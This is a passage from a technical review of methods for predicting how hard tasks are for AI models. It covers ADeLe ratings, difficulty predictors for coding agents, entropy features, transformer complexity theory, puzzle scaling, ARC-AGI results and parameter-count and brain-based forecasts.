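| All except atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On random questions, the three ratings that don't describe an ability or a kind of knowledge get about 70 percent of the way from chance to the full score. Much of these models' predictability may therefore depend on how questions are presented. This is less true on new benchmarks, where the ratings of ability and knowledge do much better than the other three. On those benchmarks, six ratings are nearly as good as 19, but the researchers picked the six using results from every benchmark, including those they later held out, which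 probably makes the six look slightly better than they are.

The questions were also cleaner than most that a forecaster will encounter. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed 27 percent, mostly because the answer key looked wrong, the question was ambiguous, or two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. The last filter kept questions on which GPT-4o's answers are easy to grade, which may be partly why GPT-4o was the most predictable model, with an AUC of 0.88. Zhou and colleagues say that errors in the remaining grades and ratings have the opposite effect, lowering the scores so that the method looks less accurate than it is. Both effects are plausible and could partly cancel out.

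Tests by outsiders would be valuable because the same group wrote the rubrics, supplied the human raters and selected the questions. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post recommending the method, is also by one of the paper's authors, who discloses this and warns of bias. The post suggests extending the scales from abilities to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. The study by Ge and colleagues tests the idea behind ADeLe with other rubrics, on agents instead of question-answering models, but it does not replicate ADeLe itself.

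### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

Ge and colleagues describe each coding task with two kinds of features, both based on the problem report, the state of the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. The first is a set of 15 ratings by a language model, on qualities such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easily someone could verify a solution. The second is an embedding, a long list of numbers that an open-weight language model computes as it reads the task.

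To convert these features into the difficulties of a Rasch fit, they choose the weights that minimise

sum of (fitted difficulty − predicted difficulty)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. An embedding can contain more numbers than a benchmark has tasks, so without a penalty the formula could match every known difficulty exactly and still predict the difficulty of new tasks badly.

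In an invented example with only two features, suppose the fitted formula is

difficulty = −1 + 0.5 × specialist knowledge − 0.4 × ease of checking

A new task with ratings of 4 and 1 has a predicted difficulty of 0.6. If the model contributes 1.2 to an agent's ability and the scaffold contributes 0.3, the agent's ability exceeds the task's difficulty by 0.9, and its chance of success is 71 percent. Putting the same model in a worse scaffold, which contributes −0.4, lowers that chance to 55 percent.

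This method produced the AUCs reported earlier, 0.841 on hidden tasks from SWE-bench Verified (baseline 0.718) and 0.696 with SWE-bench Pro hidden entirely (baseline 0.571). On hidden tasks, embeddings and ratings each beat the baseline on all four benchmarks, and combining them helped a little more. Hiding SWE-bench Pro was a fairly easy test of transfer, because it has much the same format as SWE-bench Verified, which was part of the fitting data. The only other benchmark hidden entirely was GSO, a set of code optimisation tasks, because the remaining two have many models and scaffolds that appear nowhere else.

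The formula estimates the difficulty of a task without running any agent on it, but it cannot estimate the ability of a new model. Ge and colleagues therefore left out agents whose model or scaffold was absent from the fitting data, as well as agents that use several models or an undisclosed model. They mention earlier work that estimated a model's ability from its training compute, which many developers keep secret.

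The need for a reference solution, discussed earlier, is another limitation. For some benchmarks, the task cannot be defined without one. To succeed on GSO, an agent's code must reach at least 95 percent of the speed of an expert's version, so an expert must write that version first.

The method also gives each task one difficulty for all agents, whereas ADeLe trains a separate predictor for each model. Sharing one difficulty may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. When Zhou and colleagues trained a single predictor for all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input, it scored 0.838 on random questions, 0.812 on new tasks and 0.735 on new benchmarks. But a forest can still use the name to treat models differently, which the Rasch formula can't do.

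### Using a language model's uncertainty

Krsteski and Meyer tested predictors on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, which cover web navigation, office work, mathematics and computer security as well as coding. Their most distinctive feature is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and they compute it as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of the task, its environment and the available actions, and writes up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about it. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
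2. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, reads the description and the reasoning. At each point in the reasoning, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
3. The entropy at that point is H = −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the probability of each possible token. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent, the entropy is 0.06. If two tokens are equally likely it is 0.69, and with four it is 1.39.
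4. Summary figures describe the whole sequence, such as its average, its spread, and whether uncertainty rises or falls towards the end.
5. A regression converts these figures into a predicted difficulty.

A text about a hard task should presumably contain more points where the next step is unclear. Average uncertainty could hide this, because a single surprising condition late in a description may matter more than mild uncertainty throughout. Adding how uncertainty changed over the text improved the predictions on familiar benchmarks.

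This table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty for each set of features.

| Features | Hidden tasks | Hidden benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined set adds entropy from four more models, the disagreement among all five, facts about the benchmark, and the structure of the description, so the best correlations can't be credited to entropy alone. On a new benchmark, entropy from one model is only slightly better than the description's length at predicting difficulty.

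Besides correlations, Krsteski and Meyer report how often the predictions put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order. In a comparison of regression methods using all the features, the type of regression used for the table ordered 68 percent of pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60 percent on new ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results varied so much across new benchmarks that the predictions were probably useless on some of them.

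Krsteski and Meyer estimate that running agents ten times on each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens, while computing their features would use about 4 million. Someone building a benchmark could reasonably use predictions from these features to decide which draft tasks to test first. The predictions would be less useful to a forecaster, because they give a task's difficulty only relative to the other tasks in its benchmark. To estimate the chance of success on a task, the forecaster also needs to know how hard the benchmark is overall.

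### Looking for broken and familiar tasks

Krsteski and Meyer suggest another use for the predictions, once agents have run on the tasks. The residual is

residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty

with both difficulties in standard deviations from the benchmark's average. A large positive residual means that agents found the task harder than its description suggests, perhaps because it is impossible or its tests reject good solutions. A negative residual means that they found it easier, perhaps because the solution was in their training data.

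They illustrate this with the two Django repairs mentioned earlier, both of which OpenAI's audit had discussed.

| Concern in the audit | Observed | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description omits needed information | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| Possible contamination | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

Both residuals have the expected sign, but the predictor contributed almost nothing here because it gave the two tasks the same difficulty, very close to the benchmark's average. Sorting the tasks by success rate alone would have shown that one was unusually hard and the other somewhat easy. A convincing example would be a task that the predictor rates as easy but agents fail, or one that it rates as hard but agents solve.

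Most residuals will also reflect bad predictions instead of bad tasks. If the errors follow a bell curve and the correlation is about 0.4, roughly 27 percent of ordinary tasks would have a residual of −0.56 or lower, and about 6 percent would have a residual of +1.41 or higher. The higher threshold would therefore produce more than 300 false alarms in a collection of 5,230 tasks. A reviewer with limited time could still use the residuals to choose which tasks to read first. The residuals are post-hoc for the agents that produced the results, as Krsteski and Meyer recognise when they describe the method as detection and not pure prediction.

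### Why accuracy falls on new benchmarks

ADeLe's predictions get worse on hidden benchmarks partly because the training questions cover too few combinations of demands. The 19 ratings allow a vast number of combinations, but Zhou and colleagues had only 20 benchmarks, some of which hardly overlap with the others. Hiding ChemLLMBench, for example, removes most of the questions that resemble it. A random forest predicts from the training examples most similar to the new one, so its predictions are less reliable when no similar examples are left. Zhou and colleagues expect that a better spread of training questions would make predictions as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, a testable claim that they haven't yet shown to be true.

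There were also too few very hard questions. The best models still answered a fair share of the level 5 questions correctly, and some of their estimated abilities exceed 5 only because the fitted curve extends beyond the data. A predictor has trouble learning where a model fails if its training data contains few failures. This fits the preprint's results, where hiding whole benchmarks lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.11 for the models trained to reason and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

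The contrast between GPT-4o and o1 is sharper with a simpler predictor, a logistic regression that Zhou and colleagues also fitted to the ratings. For GPT-4o, its AUC fell only from 0.852 on random questions to 0.814 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.796 to 0.607. This is a problem for forecasting because o1, which dates from December 2024, is much closer to today's models than GPT-4o is. Harder questions might fix the problem, but the failures of reasoning models might also depend on things that the rubrics don't describe.

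More data per task doesn't necessarily help either. When Krsteski and Meyer computed entropy with more language models, their predictions improved on familiar benchmarks but not consistently on new ones. They suspect that the wording and format of particular benchmarks affect every model's entropy. Averaging over several models removes effects specific to one model but strengthens those they share.

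A benchmark's scoring rules also make difficulty hard to predict. Two tasks can have similar descriptions, but agents will fail more often on the one with stricter tests. A predictor can learn how strict familiar benchmarks are, but a new task's description may not show how its graders will treat a nearly correct answer.

Even the low calibration error on new benchmarks could hide large errors on individual benchmarks. Suppose a predictor gives every question in two hidden benchmarks of equal size a 70 percent chance of success, and the model then solves 90 percent of one and 50 percent of the other. If the questions are pooled, the calibration error is zero, although the forecast was off by 20 percentage points on each benchmark. An average error of 0.04 over many hidden benchmarks is encouraging, but the error on any one new benchmark is likely to be larger.

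### Asking the model itself

If the model already exists, a forecaster can use it to estimate its own chance of success. In work that Zhou and colleagues review, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, without first proposing an answer, how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The models gave the estimate either in words or through an extra output added to the network. This approach is attractive because it may draw on information about the model's knowledge that no rating of the question contains.

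Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such estimates are no better than an external predictor's. In one of the studies supporting this conclusion, which covered more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, external predictors outperformed the models' own confidence. Some members of the ADeLe team also worked on that study. Other methods ask a model for its confidence after it has answered, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. These can help users decide whether to trust an answer, but only after the model has attempted the task.

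A probe reads the model's activations before the model answers, so it doesn't rely on what the model reports. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe was less accurate at the longer reasoning setting, perhaps because more of the outcome then depends on what happens during the reasoning. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading systems, while an ADeLe predictor needs only the model's graded answers.

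People's intuitions predict difficulty poorly, at least for individual questions. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting what GPT-4 could do. They also cite a study by Vafa and colleagues in which people who had seen a model's earlier answers overestimated how well it would do next, particularly with larger models and when the stakes were high.

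## Measures from computational and information theory

Researchers can also estimate a task's difficulty in advance from its formal structure, using the number of operations it needs, the number that must happen in order, or the length of the shortest program that could do it. Most studies convert an operation count into a success rate by fitting a curve to results.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

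Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, using the output of the layer below. A 32-layer model that answers immediately performs 32 rounds of computation, whether the question is ten tokens long or ten thousand. This fixed number of rounds looks like a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

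Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They used circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits, or networks of simple gates, that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. These circuits use NOT, AND, OR and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

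A transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, if the numbers inside it have limited precision. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 excludes problems such as solving systems of linear equations or determining whether a path connects two points in a network. If they are right, no such transformer can solve every case of these problems, however well it is trained. Their belief is unproven, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC0 could still equal the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

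Written intermediate steps relax the limit, because the model takes each token it writes as input to another pass through its layers. How much they relax it depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out this relationship for a slightly idealised transformer in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
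|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and somewhat more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

(Their own limit for log n steps was a slightly larger class, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, narrowed to TC0.)

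The table suggests that written steps should help a lot on tasks with long chains of dependent steps and very little elsewhere. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, registered this prediction after seeing part of one model's results, and compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models. Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two maths benchmarks. They added between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), which mostly test knowledge. Kurtulush had also thought that written steps might hurt on the knowledge questions, but they did not. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark that was expected to fall in between, the effect ranged from a loss of 28.7 points for the smallest model to a gain of 23.2 for the largest.

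These results are consistent with the theory but are only a weak test of it. A finite set of questions has no complexity class, since a class describes how the required computation grows with the size of the input. Kurtulush assigned the classes by judgement. When a language model independently labelled the questions by type of computation, agreement was 0.29, against a planned target of 0.7. A forecaster could also have predicted that written working helps with maths without knowing about TC0, and an earlier review of more than 100 papers had already found that it does.

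Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, ran a sharper test. They proved that a transformer can track a finite-state machine through n updates with roughly 4 × log₂ n layers, so doubling the length should cost only a few extra layers. Then they trained small transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. For each depth, they recorded the longest series that the best model handled with at least 95 percent accuracy. The results followed

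layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

with an R² of 0.93. On this line, 12 layers are enough for about 55 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310. The logarithm came from the theory, while the 4.8 and the 15.8 came from the results. This is about as good as a formal measure gets, though it covers one artificial task and models trained on nothing else.

The same paper shows that the original limit excludes little in practice. In principle, a 32-layer transformer could answer the path question for any network of up to 128 points, and an 80-layer one could do so for any network of up to 2.1 billion. Another theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, does not rely on an unproven assumption about complexity classes. However, Kurtulush calculates that, for the smallest model tested, this theorem would impose a constraint only on prompts of about 10^(10^34) tokens.

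The limit is also a worst-case result, so a model that answers correctly for 99.9 percent of networks still counts as unable to solve the problem. It applies to models that answer immediately, but most leading models now write long reasoning first. An agent that can run code needs only a short program to check any network its computer can hold.

A task in TC0 can still be hard for language models. Integer multiplication is in TC0, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out, yet it became the standard example of a task language models could not do.

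### Counting the steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) measures tasks by their computation graphs. A graph has a node for each intermediate value and an arrow from each value to those that depend on it. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 gives a last digit of 3 and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 7 × 4 = 28 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The addition depends on the carry, which depends on 7 × 9. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of such dependencies. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth.

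GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers grew to five digits. Its accuracy fell similarly on logic puzzles as the number of houses and attributes per house increased. Accuracy was lower on problems with higher average parallelism.

Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of carrying out a procedure. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when its training included worked solutions. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3 percent of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

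Dziri and colleagues' most successful advance prediction concerned partly correct answers. They calculated how much information some of the input digits provide about each digit of the answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit depends mostly on their first digits. For example, 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. They derived these shortcuts from the task alone, and the models turned out to use them.

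They also argued that failure on long problems was close to inevitable. Suppose that a model makes an error with probability ε at each step, and that once it has gone wrong, it returns to the right value with probability c at each step. Over a long chain, its chance of being right approaches at most

c / (c + ε)

If ε is 1 percent, the limit is about 1 percent when c is 0.01 percent and 90 percent when c is 9 percent. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if c is tiny, which is doubtful for newer models because they recover from more of their mistakes.

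Later results on multiplication depend heavily on whether the model can reason before answering. According to Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo, GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while the reasoning model o1 had trouble beyond nine digits. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 got 97.8 percent of products right with maximal reasoning and 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the models complied. Models that reasoned at length used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation.

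The limit has moved much less for models that answer without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90 percent of three-digit products without reasoning, but five-digit products are still too hard for frontier models. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, seems to contradict this, since GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, up to nine digits by nine digits. But the check used only seven pairs of numbers, and the models may have reasoned before answering.

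The number of steps still helps predict which products a given model will get wrong. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, define arithmetic load as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 16 and 40 × 30 a load of 8. Load explained more than half of the variation in accuracy, whether the models received the problem as text, an image or audio. It predicted accuracy almost as well as measures that count the intermediate steps. Accuracy was often near zero at loads above 100.

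A product of two nine-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 324, and three models got one right in the June check. Load can be calculated before a model is tested, but Balter and colleagues converted it into a success rate using a curve fitted to the results of particular models. A curve fitted to one generation, or to models that answer without much reasoning, is little help in predicting where the next generation will fail.

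The features that make a multiplication problem hard can also change with model size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The small models did best on products that are common in text, which suggests memorisation. The larger ones made errors typical of long multiplication and had relatively more trouble with carries. Word frequency would have been the better predictor for the small models, and the number of carries for the larger ones.

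### Which algorithms carry over to longer inputs

A transformer that has learned to add three-digit numbers may fail on ten-digit ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes predicting such failures with RASP-L, a small programming language built from operations that transformers can easily learn. According to its conjecture, a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

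The resulting predictions are not obvious from how hard people find the tasks. Sorting, counting, finding the most common item and copying a list without repeats all have short RASP-L programs, and small transformers trained on these tasks generalised to longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) recounts that addition, parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones) and copying a list with repeats have no known RASP-L program, and that transformers did not generalise on them.

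Changing the tasks gives better evidence for the conjecture than listing tasks that happen to fit it, because the result is harder to dismiss as hindsight. The 2023 study used the conjecture to find new formats for addition and parity. Transformers trained from scratch on these formats generalised strongly to longer inputs on both tasks, which nobody had achieved before.

The predictions of failure are weaker than the predictions of success. "No known program" may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough, and if people start looking after a transformer has succeeded, the conjecture can be made to fit any result. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions the predictions of success, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together and may not easily learn the short program. The predictions also depend on the architecture. In *Looped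 Transformers for Length Generalization*, models that repeat the same layers as often as a problem requires did better than the baselines on longer inputs. The conjecture is much less useful for large language models, which have been trained on addition in many formats.

### Puzzle size and the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, claimed that reasoning models collapse beyond a certain level of complexity. The researchers tested models on four puzzles of increasing size and measured complexity as the minimum number of moves needed to solve each one. On each puzzle, accuracy dropped to zero at some size. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too large for them, although they had room to write more.

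One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help and no disk ever on top of a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to go on top of it. So

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1

One disk needs 1 move, two need 3, three need 7, and n disks need 2ⁿ − 1. The table shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it got each move right with the same probability.

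| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% |

The models in the study began to collapse at seven or eight disks. A solver that gets 99 percent of moves right would do the same, even if its ability stayed constant across puzzle sizes, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves on which it can make a mistake.

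*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised a different objection, that a full list of moves may be too long for a model to write. It asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though it describes the test as preliminary. Shojaee and colleagues have a good answer on length. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. Still, the program test separates knowing a method from carrying it out hundreds of times without a slip. (It is weaker evidence that the models could have worked the method out, since the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise.)

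The number of moves is also a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is to solve. The full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi fits in a sentence: on odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves but no search. In Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, solutions are much shorter but each move offers many options. Five moves with 20 options each allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences. A model could therefore make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail to find five in Blocks World, which the *Comment* suggests was happening.

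The results on a third puzzle, River Crossing, were partly due to an error in the test, which included some starting positions that had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable positions, and the models solved instances with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

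Even that threshold depended on the scaffold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. This does not show that a newer model could write out the whole solution in a single response, but a forecaster who had treated eight disks as the limit for AI systems would have been wrong within months.

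### The probability of the task and its answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. They reasoned that a model's accuracy should depend on how common the task is and how probable the input and the correct answer are as text. This should hold even for tasks like decoding a cipher, where the probability of the text has no bearing on which answer is correct.

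Bayes' rule shows why the answer's probability should matter:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model is slightly unsure how to decode a message and has two candidate sentences. The coded letters favour the first, which is correct, by 100 to 1, but the second is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text, so the combined odds favour the second by 10 to 1. A model that was certain about the cipher would not make this mistake, so the effect should shrink as models get better at decoding.

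McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. It was also much better at rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places and is popular on internet forums, than at rarer shifts that are no harder to carry out. The theory had predicted the direction of these effects but not their size.

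In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. The model did far better overall, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but the answer's probability still affected its accuracy, as predicted, even though the new training could easily have removed this effect. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

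ADeLe's atypicality rating relies on a similar idea, but a language model can calculate the probability of a sentence without a rubric. The calculation requires the correct answer, so the measure works for benchmarks but not for questions nobody has answered yet.

### The shortest program

A more general measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. The list of 32,767 moves that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi has low complexity, because a program of a few lines can print it. A list of the same number of coin tosses is almost certainly complex, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it.

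No program can compute this measure for all data. Suppose a 5,000-bit program could. With a few more instructions, it could search through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The whole program might be 6,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. Compressing the data gives an upper limit, but there is no general way to show that a shorter program doesn't exist. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which matters a lot for small puzzles.

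Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time as well, so a short program that takes a billion years counts as simple. Leonid Levin's version adds a charge for time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20, and a 15-bit program that runs for 8 steps scores 18. Levin's version is computable because a search can abandon any program that has already run too long to achieve the lowest score.

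José Hernández-Orallo, who later co-authored ADeLe, used a variant of this measure to build the C-test, which he described in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2000). Test-takers must give the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x interleaves two simpler ones, has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Hernández-Orallo set these difficulties before anyone took the test, and people did worse on the more complex series.

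Whether such a number predicts a machine's performance depends on how the machine was built, because a complex series is no harder than a simple one for a program with the right rules built in. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that got roughly average human scores on several IQ tests, which contain many questions of this kind, but could do almost nothing else.

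François Chollet tried to allow for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by making difficulty relative to what a system has already had the chance to learn. His generalization difficulty is

extra program length needed, given the best solution to the training tasks / length of the shortest full solution

If the shortest solution to a new task is 1,000 bits long and a system could reuse 950 bits of what its training tasks required, the generalization difficulty is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If the system could reuse nothing, the difficulty is 1. The same task can be hard for one system and easy for another that has trained on similar tasks. Both lengths in the ratio are Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and outsiders rarely know what a leading language model was trained on.

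### What ARC-AGI predicted

Chollet designed the benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1 with this idea in mind, although he did not calculate the generalization difficulty of its tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task and require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

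The design implied that systems that mainly reuse what they have learned would do badly, however much they had learned. This prediction held for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 percent in 2024, while scores on most other benchmarks rose sharply. Few measures of task difficulty have predicted performance as well over such a large increase in scale.

Later progress also fits the theory. When o1 appeared, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, argued that a model answering in a single pass can only reapply programs it has memorised, while a model that writes intermediate steps can combine those programs into new ones. OpenAI's o3, which wrote many more intermediate steps, scored between 75.7 and 87.5 percent in December 2024, depending on how much computation it used. In July 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.

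AI scores rose much faster on a newer version, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of interactive environments whose rules and goals the system has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. At its release in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the scaffold that the foundation applies to every model.

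The starting score was low partly because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI systems find hard. A score near zero at release is evidence that the designers chose well, but it reveals very little about how soon a better system will arrive. Readers also cannot tell from the public scores how much of the later rise comes from a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and how much from practice on games of this type.

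On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a second scaffold, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. A measure computed from the environments alone could not have predicted the gap of 37 percentage points between the two scores, because the model and the benchmark were the same in both runs.

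## Measures of the model: size, brain comparisons and generalization

Researchers have tried to infer what a model will be able to do from its size, from comparisons with the brain, and from properties of its trained weights. They can try this even when the model has no test results.

### Parameter count

Developers choose a model's number of parameters before they train it, so this is an advance measure even for a model that nobody has built. Forecasters tend to read a larger number as a sign of greater ability. Classical learning theory treated it as a warning, because a model with many adjustable values can fit its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The generalization gap is the error rate on new examples minus the error rate on the training examples. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, a standard result limits it to

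generalization gap ≤ √(d / n)

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the model could fit under every possible labelling. For neural networks, d grows at least as fast as the number of parameters. With 50,000 examples and a d of 500, the gap is at most about 0.10. With a d of 1.6 million the limit is 5.7, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 1.

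Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 how little this theory explains about neural networks. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. It classified all the training pictures correctly, and 86 percent of new ones. When they trained the same network on random labels, it still fitted every training picture, but its accuracy on new ones fell to 10 percent, which is chance. The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with the real labels and 90 with the random ones. Since the architecture and the amount of data were the same, no measure that depends only on size can account for both gaps.

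Work on "double descent" then showed that the expected relationship can reverse. As a network grows, its error on new examples often falls at first and then rises, as the classical theory predicts, until the network is just large enough to fit all its training data. Beyond that point the error can fall again. A network at the threshold can fit the data, including the noise, in very few ways, while a much larger one can fit them in many, and training tends to find a smoother fit.

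Size can also rank language models in the wrong order. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computation as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which has 280 billion. A smaller model needs less computation per token, so Chinchilla could train on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Only the loss ranks Chinchilla higher, since Gopher has more parameters and the two models used about the same training compute.

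Parameter count is still a reasonable guide to capability within a family of models trained on the same text, where larger models usually do better. It is less useful for comparing families, because some models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token and many developers no longer publish their parameter counts.

### From brain computation to dates

Researchers compare models with the brain to estimate how large a model must be to do what people do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started with the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take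 10^14 instructions a second. Extending the trend in computer prices, Moravec expected machines of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,599 at its launch in 2022, can do about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. But that hardware alone isn't enough to produce a humanlike robot, and the forecast mattered mainly because Moravec expected AI performance to keep pace with hardware.

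Estimates of the brain's computing power were less stable than the price trend. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls a first estimate of 10^12 operations a second, based on switching in the brain, and a second of 10^13, based on the retina. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons then raised the estimate to 10^14. Each estimate was available in advance, but this tenfold increase came from a choice that looks arbitrary.

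Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built a much more elaborate version. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The main calculation has five steps:

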